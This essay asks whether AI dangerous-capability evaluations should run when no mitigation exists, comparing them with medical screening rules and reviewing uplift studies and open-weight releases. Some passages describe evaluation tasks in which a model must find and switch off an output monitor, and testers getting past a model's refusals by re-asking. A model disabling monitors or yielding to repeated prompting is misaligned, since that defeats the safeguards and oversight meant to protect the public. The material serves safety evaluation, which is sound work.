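# Should dangerous capability evaluations be run when nothing can fix what they find?

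## Dangerous capability evaluations and what it means to have no mitigation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make serious harm easier, such as helping an amateur grow a pathogen or breaking into a company's network. AI developers usually run these tests before release and use the scores to decide what safeguards a model needs. The tests measure ability, not willingness to help. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still have the chemistry knowledge to answer them, and evaluators want to find out whether it does.

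A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk from a hazard, such as a filter on the model's answers or a decision not to release the model. The researchers who proposed dangerous capability evaluations expected a bad score to lead to some mitigation. Sometimes, though, the result is detection-only, meaning that the evaluators know the hazard exists but have no technical means of dealing with it. Doctors have long argued over a similar problem, whether to screen healthy people for a disease that nobody can treat. How far their arguments apply to AI depends first on what these evaluations are and what "no mitigation" means.

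The idea took its present form in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which proposed testing models for abilities that could contribute to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and policy institutes. The paper listed nine abilities, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition, deception, AI development and self-proliferation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself elsewhere and pay for its own computing. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the proposal into working tests. According to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such evaluations, these tests covered cyber skills, self-proliferation and a model's reasoning about itself.

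Dangerous capability evaluations in 2026 focus on biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, autonomy (long tasks without human help) and AI research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation and deception. Models' scores have risen quickly. By the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that models could beat PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and complete cyber tasks that usually require ten years of experience.

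Developers do most of the testing, since they have the fullest access to their own models, and governments do the next most. Government testers include AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that all five major American developers were voluntarily giving CAISI early access. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

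Independent groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI make up the rest of the field and work under tighter limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that outside evaluators usually get days when they need weeks, and can often only send the model questions and read its replies. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

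### How a test runs

Evaluators begin with a threat model, a concrete account of who might do harm, with which ability, and how. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) described seven threat models that Google DeepMind was then tracking. Two concerned biology. In one, the model helps an amateur who could not otherwise make a biological weapon, and in the other, it helps an expert make a more dangerous one. These call for different tests because a model may give an amateur a great deal of uplift (how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it) and an expert none.

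The next type of evaluation uses tasks that stand in for the real harm. One of AISI's is a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete the rest of the attack alone. Other tasks are small and odd. In one of Phuong's examples, a model has to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocks swear words in its output. To succeed, it has to work out that the monitor exists and switch it off.

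The third step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to bring out the most a model can do. They try better prompts, give the model software tools, allow many attempts or train it further on similar tasks. They also try to prevent refusals, which hide what the model can do. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Scores depend a good deal on how much effort goes into elicitation. Phuong's team raised its models' results by about 30% in a few weeks.

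In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on a simulated network attack. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it initial access. They added that a real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

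Last, a developer compares the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. The safety framework is the developer's policy for linking scores to safeguards and release decisions. Google DeepMind intended its tests to provide warning some time before a model became dangerous, but Phuong said in 2024 that the existing tasks were too easy for a high score to justify drastic action. The comparison can also be inconclusive. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI warned in 2025 that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some of their models.

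*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that developers typically use dangerous capability evaluations to argue that a model lacks the ability to cause severe harm and therefore needs no mitigations. If the model's score crosses the threshold, the developer applies mitigations, ideally ones it has prepared in advance based on forecasts. If the forecasts are wrong, the model may cross the threshold before the mitigations are ready.

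### Testing before and after safeguards

A score means little unless the reader knows which version of the model was tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions. The pre-mitigation model refuses nothing, so its score approximates the worst that someone could do with unrestricted access. Developers often have to build this version separately, because they train a model to be capable and to refuse at the same time. The post-mitigation model is the one the public uses, with its refusals and filters in place. Testing it shows how well the safeguards work against attacks that evaluators know about. The result is a lower bound on the harm, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's refusals).

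Bowen and colleagues combined the two results as follows. A "hosted" model runs on the developer's own servers, and users reach it over the internet. An "open-weight" model is one that anyone can run themselves after downloading its parameters, called weights.

| | The public version reliably refuses dangerous requests | The public version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Hosted and open-weight release are both likely safe | Release may be safe, but later models will need better safeguards |
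| Dangerous capability found | Hosted release may be safe with restrictions; open-weight release is not | No release of any kind without stronger safeguards |

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tried the scheme on four models from 2024. They had no pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions worded mildly enough that the models hardly ever refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. If the threshold for dangerous ability is 60% accuracy, o1 might be fit for hosted release and GPT-4o would not be. At 80%, neither counts as dangerous. The verdict can therefore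 depend heavily on the threshold, and the researchers called their thresholds arbitrary. Since 39 questions is also a small sample, the exercise is more informative about the method than about the models.

Companies were slow to report both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. Bowen and colleagues found in their survey that Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic reported only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5. OpenAI reported both for o1.

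When no technical safeguard exists, there is no post-mitigation model to test, so a detection-only evaluation gives only a pre-mitigation score. Much the same is true of open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals. The pre-mitigation score is then the best guide to the capabilities the public will have access to.

### Four things "no mitigation" can mean

People use "no mitigation" to describe at least four different kinds of hazard situation, and the case for testing differs in each.

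**A hazard may have no mitigation because nobody knows how to fix it.** The clearest example is deleting a dangerous ability from a finished model. Researchers have worked on this for years, under the name unlearning, because a model with no knowledge of pathogens could not leak any. Shah and colleagues judged in 2025 that unlearning "has so far remained elusive technically", and that it might damage legitimate uses too much even if it worked. A developer that hosts its model can still manage the hazard with refusals, monitoring and restricted access, even though it cannot remove the ability.

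**Others know how to fix the problem, but the developer has not done it.** When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or from carrying out offensive operations. The American models in the same comparison had such safeguards, which the agencies switched off for testing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Safeguards may be missing because of cost, haste or a deliberate choice. In any of these cases, a bad result can be used to press the developer to do what others already do.

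**Withholding a model's weights works only if competitors do it too.** Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. Such a delay protects the public only until another company publishes weights that are as good. One reason Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development was worry about being the only company to hold back. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that rule, Moonshot may publish more dangerous weights each time another company advances the frontier. A test result has some value if it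 helps competitors agree on a response, and much less if each company considers it alone.

**It is too late to mitigate because the weights are public.** A developer that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban users, patch a weakness or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times.

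Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most serious case so far. Moonshot took a precaution that is possible only before release: it removed cyber-related material from the data and exercises used in training, while keeping general coding skill. It offered the model on its own servers in October and promised the weights by November 4 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this freely downloadable model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. Removing the data may have made the model weaker, but it did not keep the model well behind the closed ones, perhaps because general coding skill carries over to hacking. Moonshot can use this finding when it trains its next model, but it cannot recall the weights it has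 already released.

### Whether holding a model back counts

The four situations change again if withholding, delaying or restricting a model counts as a mitigation, and the literature mostly treats it as one. Shah and colleagues list restricting access to vetted users as a mitigation, alongside refusals and monitoring. Shevlane and colleagues went further in 2023, writing that a sufficiently worrying result should lead the developer to delay or pause a training run, train a smaller model, or not deploy at all. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a recent example of limiting access.

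Withholding a model seems to count as a mitigation if it lowers the chance that an attacker gets hold of a dangerous ability, even if it costs the developer money. One can object that this stretches the word until it means very little, since any product is safe if nobody uses it, and a company that cannot sell its model has hardly solved the problem. Withholding also leaves some risk, because thieves may steal the weights and the developer's own staff may use the model internally, which Shevlane and colleagues thought could need its own evaluation. But filters are also expensive and imperfect, and they are still called mitigations.

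On this reading, a developer that has not yet released its model always has a mitigation. When it says that nothing can fix what a test might find, it can only mean that it knows of no fix that would let it release the model as planned. That may be true and important, but it is about what the developer is willing to give up. Whether such a developer should test depends largely on whether a bad result would really make it withhold the model.

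An outside tester of a published open-weight model is in a much worse position. The tester cannot filter or withdraw the model, and neither can the company that made it. The only mitigations left are outside the model. Shah and colleagues call these societal readiness, and their example is using AI to patch flaws in critical infrastructure quickly. This is feasible for cyber hazards, but the time is limited. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure. Defenders can use those months to prepare, provided that someone has tested the closed models and told them what is coming. But the tester relies on others to do the patching. If those people do not listen, or if the hazard has no equivalent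 of a software patch, there may be no mitigation for what a test of published weights finds.

Government institutes often sit between these positions. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23. That left Moonshot four days in which it could still mitigate the problem by withholding the weights, while the two agencies that had found the missing safeguards could do little except tell people. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported in August.

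### Two decisions

Whether to run a test and whether to publish its result are separate decisions, and a good argument against one may not apply to the other. Running a test takes staff time and may require a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which someone could steal. Publishing the result may tell attackers what is possible. A developer worried about informing attackers can still run the test and share the result with only a few people. Bowen and colleagues also suggested that companies could state publicly only whether a model had crossed a threshold, and give the details to a government institute in confidence. Where developers must report whatever they find, deciding to run a test partly settles whether the result will be published.

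Suppose a model may have a dangerous capability, and no technical safeguard would be available if it did. The first question is whether a particular tester should run the evaluation, given what that tester, and anyone it could inform, could still do about the result. The second is who should learn of the hazard if the tester finds it, when, and in how much detail.

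## The medical rule against screening without treatment

Public health doctors have a well-known rule about testing people who have no symptoms: they should be able to treat what they find. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, gave the rule its standard form. Wilson was a medical officer at Britain's Ministry of Health and Jungner a clinical chemist in Sweden. They wrote for the World Health Organization after American health departments had begun testing the public for many diseases at once. Their ten principles, slightly shortened, are:

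1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The disease has an early stage that doctors can recognise.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The population finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops.
8. Doctors agree on whom to treat.
9. The cost is reasonable compared with other medical spending.
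10. Screening continues over time and is not a single campaign.

Wilson and Jungner thought that being able to treat the disease was "perhaps the most important" condition for screening. By this they meant that starting treatment before symptoms appear must lead to a better outcome than starting it afterwards. Otherwise, the test only tells patients sooner that they are ill, which they thought could do "actual harm". Lung cancer was one of their examples. Mass chest X-rays found tumours before patients noticed anything wrong, but in at least one survey these patients did little better, if at all, than those who came in with symptoms.

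The treatment also has to be available where the patients live. In *What Price Screening?*, Rowland (1970) estimated the extra work that a full screening programme would create for clinics in Bristol, a city with about 283,000 adults aged 20 to 74. Existing clinics could not have coped with it. If two-thirds of those adults came for tests every three years, clinics would have to carry out about 2,230 extra glucose tolerance tests a year. They would also have to investigate about 1,560 people for raised eye pressure and 320 women for possible breast cancer, about 37 of whom would need a mastectomy.

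An earlier American list, from 1955, was more lenient about facilities. It allowed screening without them if the community might be willing to deal with the needs the results revealed, according to *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* (Schielen, 2025).

The principle about agreeing on whom to treat is meant for borderline results. In one British survey, about 16% of adults over 21 had "diabetes" by a common blood-sugar criterion, and nobody knew whether treating the mild cases did any good. Wilson and Jungner wanted doctors to decide in advance who counted as a patient, and to treat only the clear cases until trials showed whether treating the mild ones helped. They warned that without an agreed policy, some people who needed treatment would not get it and others would get years of treatment they did not need.

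All of this applies to case-finding, Wilson and Jungner's term for testing meant to bring people to treatment. They had different standards for surveys, which test a population to learn how common a disease is and how it develops. Surveys often had to come first, because without them nobody could know whether early treatment worked.

### Why an unrequested test needs a stronger justification

The conditions are strict because the patient did not ask for the test. *Screening for Disease* (Skrabanek 1991) quotes the British epidemiologists Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland, who made this point in 1971. When a patient asks for help, they wrote, the doctor does the best he can and is not to blame for gaps in medical knowledge. But a doctor who approaches healthy people, they argued, should have "conclusive evidence that screening can alter the natural history of disease" for a significant share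 of them.

Thomas McKeown, whom Rowland quotes, argued in 1968 that offering someone a test implies a promise, because the person will assume that doctors can do something useful with whatever they find. He thought the promise held even when patients requested screening, because people who ask for it believe it works. He made exceptions for research and for "the protection of public health". Skrabanek, a Dublin physician and fierce critic of mass screening, added an eleventh principle to the list: people should know the risks of screening as well as its benefits before they agree to it.

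The case against screening for untreatable disease can then run as follows:

1. A test that nobody asked for must benefit the people who take it.
2. The benefit can come only through treatment.
3. A positive result without treatment harms the person who receives it.
4. So doctors should not screen people for diseases they cannot treat.

The conclusion follows from the claims about benefit alone. The claim about harm strengthens the argument, because if an untreatable result did no harm, even a small or speculative benefit might justify the test.

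### Newborn screening and benefits other than treatment

The longest argument over whether screening can help only by leading to treatment has been about newborns. Newborn screening began in the 1960s with phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder that causes severe intellectual disability unless the baby starts a special diet very early. The test needs only a drop of blood from the heel, and the diet works, so PKU fits Wilson and Jungner's rule very well.

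Laboratories later adopted tandem mass spectrometry, a technique that measures many substances in the same drop of blood. Friedman, Cornel and colleagues (2017), in *Genomic newborn screening*, point out that a laboratory can then test for another disorder at almost no cost by adjusting its software. By 2008 most American babies were being tested for 30 to 50 disorders, according to the President's Council on Bioethics' *The Changing Moral Focus of Newborn Screening* (2008).

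Some doctors wanted to go much further. In 2006 Duane Alexander, who directed the US government's child health institute, and his colleague Peter van Dyck called the rule of screening only for treatable disease a "dogma". They proposed that doctors screen for every medically significant genetic marker unless there was a specific reason not to. They argued that if doctors don't look for a disease until they can treat it, affected children will be found only after symptoms appear. By then it is too late to try a preventive treatment, so nobody develops one.

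Families may benefit too. Cornel, Rigter and colleagues (2020), in *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases*, give the example of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where an early diagnosis might spare a family many hospital visits and unnecessary tests, and can also tell the parents about the risk to their next child. In *Australian public perspectives on genomic newborn screening* (2024), members of the public wanted untreatable conditions included in screening for much the same reasons, and because parents would have time to adjust.

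Screening for cystic fibrosis in New Zealand is a good test of these arguments. Forman, Coyle and colleagues (2012), several of whom worked for patient groups, report in *Screening criteria* that researchers added the disease to the national programme in 1983, although it did not strictly meet the criteria and had no fully effective treatment. The health ministry was reluctant to continue, but patient groups lobbied and politicians made the screening permanent. By the end of 2010, it had led to early care for 354 children. Friedman and colleagues cite later studies in which children diagnosed through screening did moderately better, thanks to earlier help with diet and breathing.

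The rule would have blocked the screening that helped produce this evidence. But doctors could already help these children, though not cure them. Medicines also improved over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from screening.

Type 1 diabetes is a more recent case. Blood antibodies can show years in advance that a child is likely to develop the disease, but nobody can prevent it. Lechsner, Holl and Steger (2026), in *Screening for diabetes mellitus type 1 in the pediatric general population*, report that one drug can delay it by two or three years, but most screening programmes test children at ages two and six, and regulators have not approved the drug for children under eight.

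A warning may still help, because parents can watch for the first symptoms. In a German screening study, fewer than 5% of the children had ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, when their diabetes began, compared with the usual 20–30% in Germany. However, the families in such studies are unusually motivated, and one critic attributes the improvement to teaching parents about the disease, which does not require an antibody test. Some parents also stay anxious for years.

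Defenders of the traditional rule accept that families can benefit but doubt that this justifies testing every baby. Rahimzadeh, Friedman and colleagues argue in *Exome/Genome-Wide Testing in Newborn Screening* (2022) that testing the parents' own genes would work better and would avoid using the child for the parents' benefit. *Fostering caring relationships* (2018) describes another worry, that parents who do not want to hear about untreatable diseases may refuse screening altogether. Doctors would then miss babies they could have treated.

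An influential 2005 report by the American College of Medical Genetics recommended adding every disease that multi-disorder tests could detect to the screening list, whether or not it met Wilson and Jungner's criteria. The President's Council sided with the traditional criteria in 2008. VQR's *When Knowing May Not Help* (2008) describes the Council's recommendations as a rejection of the "technological imperative", the habit of testing for things because we can.

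Policy is still divided over who must benefit from screening. *Policy-making and implementation for newborn bloodspot screening in Europe* (2023) contrasts the UK's screening committee, which requires a direct benefit to the person screened, with EURORDIS, an alliance of rare-disease patient groups, which thinks that benefit to the family is enough. The American advisory committee counted family benefits at first but stopped doing so in 2012, according to *The Progress and Future of US Newborn Screening* (2022).

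The diabetes case suggests that treatment is not the only way screening can help. Cornel and colleagues describe a shift from asking whether a disease is treatable to asking whether it is "actionable", which seems a better question. But someone should still be able to say in advance what the action would be. Otherwise nearly any test would pass, since its results might prove useful one day.

### HIV testing before effective therapy

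Doctors screened people to protect others long before HIV. Wilson and Jungner noted that health services introduced mass chest X-rays mainly to stop the spread of tuberculosis, and secondarily to prolong the patient's own life. Mass blood tests for syphilis had a similar purpose. But doctors could treat syphilis, and by the 1950s they could treat tuberculosis too.

For years, doctors had very little to offer people with HIV. American regulators licensed the first antibody test in March 1985. The first drug against the virus, AZT, followed in 1987, and the drug combinations that keep it under control came into use only in 1996. If doctors had applied the principle of accepted treatment strictly, they would not have screened anyone in 1985.

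However, the test's first major use was on donated blood. Blood banks tested each donation and threw away the ones that tested positive. This protected patients from infected blood without requiring a treatment for HIV, because the blood bank only had to be able to discard the bag. The donor gained little and might get terrible news.

Testing people in clinics was harder to justify. Health officials hoped that people who learned they were infected would take more care to protect their partners, but that depended on how each person responded. People who tested positive could also lose a job, a home or health insurance, and some gay organisations in the United States advised their members not to take the test. Officials responded in part by offering anonymous testing with counselling, which reduced the risk to the person tested while treatment had hardly changed.

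An unrequested test can therefore be justified without benefiting the person tested, if it protects other people. This is McKeown's public health exception, and later writers have kept it. *Towards responsible ctDNA-based multi-cancer screening* (2022) requires strong evidence of benefit to those screened but exempts cases such as controlling a pandemic, where society's interests may take precedence.

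The claim that an untreatable result harms its recipient is better supported, but the harm varies a good deal with how doctors and employers handle the result. Researchers have since tried to measure this harm in families with Huntington's, Alzheimer's and Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Even where the harm is serious, it may be smaller than the harm the test prevents.

### Whom an AI test has to benefit

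Unlike medical screening, which is done for the patient's good, a dangerous capability evaluation is not run for the good of the model being tested. The people with the most at stake are those an attacker could hurt with the model's help, and they asked for neither the test nor the model.

Cochrane and Holland put the burden of proof on the doctor because the doctor was interfering with people who had been getting on with their lives. The doctor had not given them the disease, whereas an AI developer has created the hazard it is testing for and plans to expose other people to it. It seems fair to expect the developer to show that the model is safe enough to release, and testing is one of the main ways to do that.

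A closer medical comparison may be a company that tests a new drug for toxicity. The lack of an antidote would not excuse the company from testing, because it could choose not to sell the drug. The comparison is imperfect because regulators can keep a toxic drug off the market, whereas an AI developer may be free to release a model whatever the test shows. If the developer would release it anyway, the test protects people only if somebody else acts on the result.

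Skrabanek's requirement of informed consent has no workable equivalent in AI evaluation, because a developer cannot ask everyone whom a cyberattack or an epidemic might affect. This is partly a reason to test, since people who cannot refuse a risk depend on someone else to check it. But it also makes evaluators responsible for the dangers of the test itself. If someone steals a test version of the model that refuses no requests, the same people may be harmed, again without having agreed to the risk.

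### What takes the place of treatment

Before release, an AI developer is in much the same position as a blood bank in 1985. The developer can withhold a model even if it cannot remove the dangerous ability. Doctors have no equivalent option in ordinary screening. The rule against testing without treatment therefore gives a developer very little excuse for not testing an unreleased model, provided it would act on a bad result.

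Nobody can withhold a model once its weights are public. Testing it is then closer to screening children for type 1 diabetes, since the only use of the result is to help people prepare. AISI's December report on the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot, helps companies that strengthen their networks in response. It does not protect companies that never hear of it or have no staff to act on it.

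Wilson and Jungner's point about lung cancer applies here too. An early finding is more useful than a late one only if someone can use the extra time. When AISI and CAISI assessed the earlier Kimi K3, four days remained before the planned release, which was enough time to postpone it but hardly enough to build and test new safeguards. The same finding a few months earlier would have left more options.

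Alexander and van Dyck's argument about research also applies to AI, but only in part. People who design safeguards need dangerous models to try them on, so a ban on testing until safeguards exist could prevent the safeguards from ever being developed. But doctors wanted to screen every baby partly because patients with rare diseases are hard to find. AI researchers do not have this problem because they can copy a model and run as many experiments on it as their computers allow. The research argument is therefore a good reason to study some models closely, but a weaker reason to run every test on every model. Such close study is more like one of Wilson and Jungner's surveys than like case-finding, so their rule does not cover it.

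### Whom a positive result can harm

A diagnosis can cause a patient anxiety or the loss of insurance, but these harms don't apply to a model. A bad evaluation result can hurt the developer, by delaying a release or creating legal trouble if it releases the model anyway, so the developer may prefer not to know. Patients often have good reason not to want to know about an untreatable disease, and doctors generally respect their wishes. But a developer has a much weaker claim to remain ignorant, because most of the consequences of not testing fall on other people, while a patient who declines a test for Huntington's disease bears most of the consequences personally.

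Evaluations can still harm the public if attackers learn from a result what a model can do for them. The developer can usually deal with this by restricting access to the report, much as anonymous HIV testing was a better answer to discrimination than abandoning the test.

### What survives of the rule

The ban on testing without treatment does not apply to AI, at least for models that someone can still withhold, but the duty to have a plan for a positive result still does. Wilson and Jungner's principles on treatment, facilities and whom to treat are all parts of such a plan. For an AI developer, the plan would cover what the developer will do if the model crosses a capability threshold, whether it has the people and authority to do it, and which outsiders it will tell.

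The plan should also cover borderline scores, such as those of the 2025 models whose developers could not rule out dangerous abilities. Wilson and Jungner would have told most borderline patients that they were healthy, because the treatment was unpleasant and might last a lifetime. That is probably the wrong default for AI, where a missed hazard harms people other than the developer. Wilson and Jungner were stricter about infectious diseases, because a missed case of tuberculosis could spread.

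A plan is arguably too much to ask when the hazard is new and nobody knows what would help. The 1955 list suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to allow testing without a ready response if the finding might plausibly lead people to create one, as when a government institute shows defenders a kind of attack they have not prepared for. But the tester should be able to say who those people are, because otherwise the exception could justify almost any test.

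The duty not to test merely because one can also applies to AI, though in a weaker form. *Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora's box closed?* (Kwee, Yakar and colleagues, 2023) proposes software that blacks out the organs a doctor does not need to see, because doctors find it hard to ignore an abnormality once they have noticed it. Most such abnormalities are harmless, and investigating them can hurt the patient. An AI developer should not avoid looking in this way, because a model's knowledge of pathogens is just as dangerous if nobody measures it.

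But evaluators have limited time, and tests are easy to add once the software to run them exists, as they were in newborn screening. An outside group that gets only a few days with a model should probably start with the tests whose results someone is prepared to act on.

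## False positives and false negatives

An evaluator with a plan for a bad result still needs to know how often such results are wrong. Doctors describe a test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. A dangerous capability evaluation is positive when the model scores high enough to count as dangerous. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that test positive, and its specificity is the share of harmless models that test negative.

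After a positive result, a developer mainly wants to know how likely it is that the model really is dangerous. This is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on the accuracy of the test and also on how common dangerous models are. If D means that a model is dangerous and + means that it tests positive, Bayes' rule gives:

P(D | +) = P(+ | D) × P(D) / P(+)

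Here P(+ | D) is the sensitivity. Positive results come both from dangerous models and from harmless ones that the test wrongly flags, and it flags harmless models at a rate of 1 − specificity. If p is the share of models that are dangerous, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose evaluators run a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 models.

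| | If 10% of models are dangerous | If 1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 100 | 10 |
| Dangerous models caught | 80 | 8 |
| Dangerous models missed | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless models flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 47% | about 7% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but it does worse in the second because even a tenth of the harmless models there far outnumber the dangerous ones.

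These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rates for AI tests. To measure them, researchers would need models they already knew to be dangerous or harmless. The share of dangerous models is also unknown and probably rises with each generation.

A doctor who doubts a positive result usually orders another test. In the 1% case, a second positive result from an equally accurate test would raise the positive predictive value from about 7% to 39%. But this holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. The errors of two multiple-choice virology exams probably aren't, because a model that knows a lot but can't help anyone in a laboratory would pass both.

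### What a high score proves

A false positive, in this setting, is a model that passes the test but gives no real uplift. (A model that gives real uplift which nobody ever misuses is a different problem, closer to overdiagnosis.)

Luca Righetti, who later helped run a large laboratory trial of uplift, argued in 2024 that easy tests produce many false positives. A model that answers hard biology questions as well as PhD students do may still be unable to adapt a procedure to a particular laboratory. Even if it can do that for experts, an amateur may not know what to ask it, or may contaminate the samples. Even if it helps amateurs in a good laboratory, a terrorist may have only a garage. Easy tests therefore have high sensitivity but low specificity. A model that fails one is probably safe, because it is unlikely to manage the harder steps, but passing shows only that the model needs a harder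 test.

Righetti worried that models would soon pass every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. Righetti proposed starting from a test that would convince people. Non-experts would get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI, and the other half would have only the internet.

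The tests that companies ran in 2025 were far from this. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at eight companies and found that the most common type of test was a set of questions that a computer can grade. Such question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One popular set asks models to find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg rated the Virology Capabilities Test more highly because it asks about practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. Still, none of the question sets measured manual skill or the ability to get access to a laboratory. They concluded that a low score was a good sign, but that a high one was "highly ambiguous".

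High scores have since become normal. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 open-weight models on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, while expert biologists typically score no more than 31% on questions in their own fields. A developer that used the expert score as its capability threshold would have to call all 13 models dangerous.

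### Controlled studies of uplift

A controlled uplift study compares a group that works with a model to a group that has only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, run by the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

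The models may still have helped somewhat. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the success rates they saw, the trial's statistical power (in effect, its sensitivity) to detect a doubling of the odds was only about 36%. It would have missed an effect of that size about two times in three.

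*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a human protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. But experts helped participants who got stuck, and with groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

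The effect is much larger when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, draws on both kinds of result to suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

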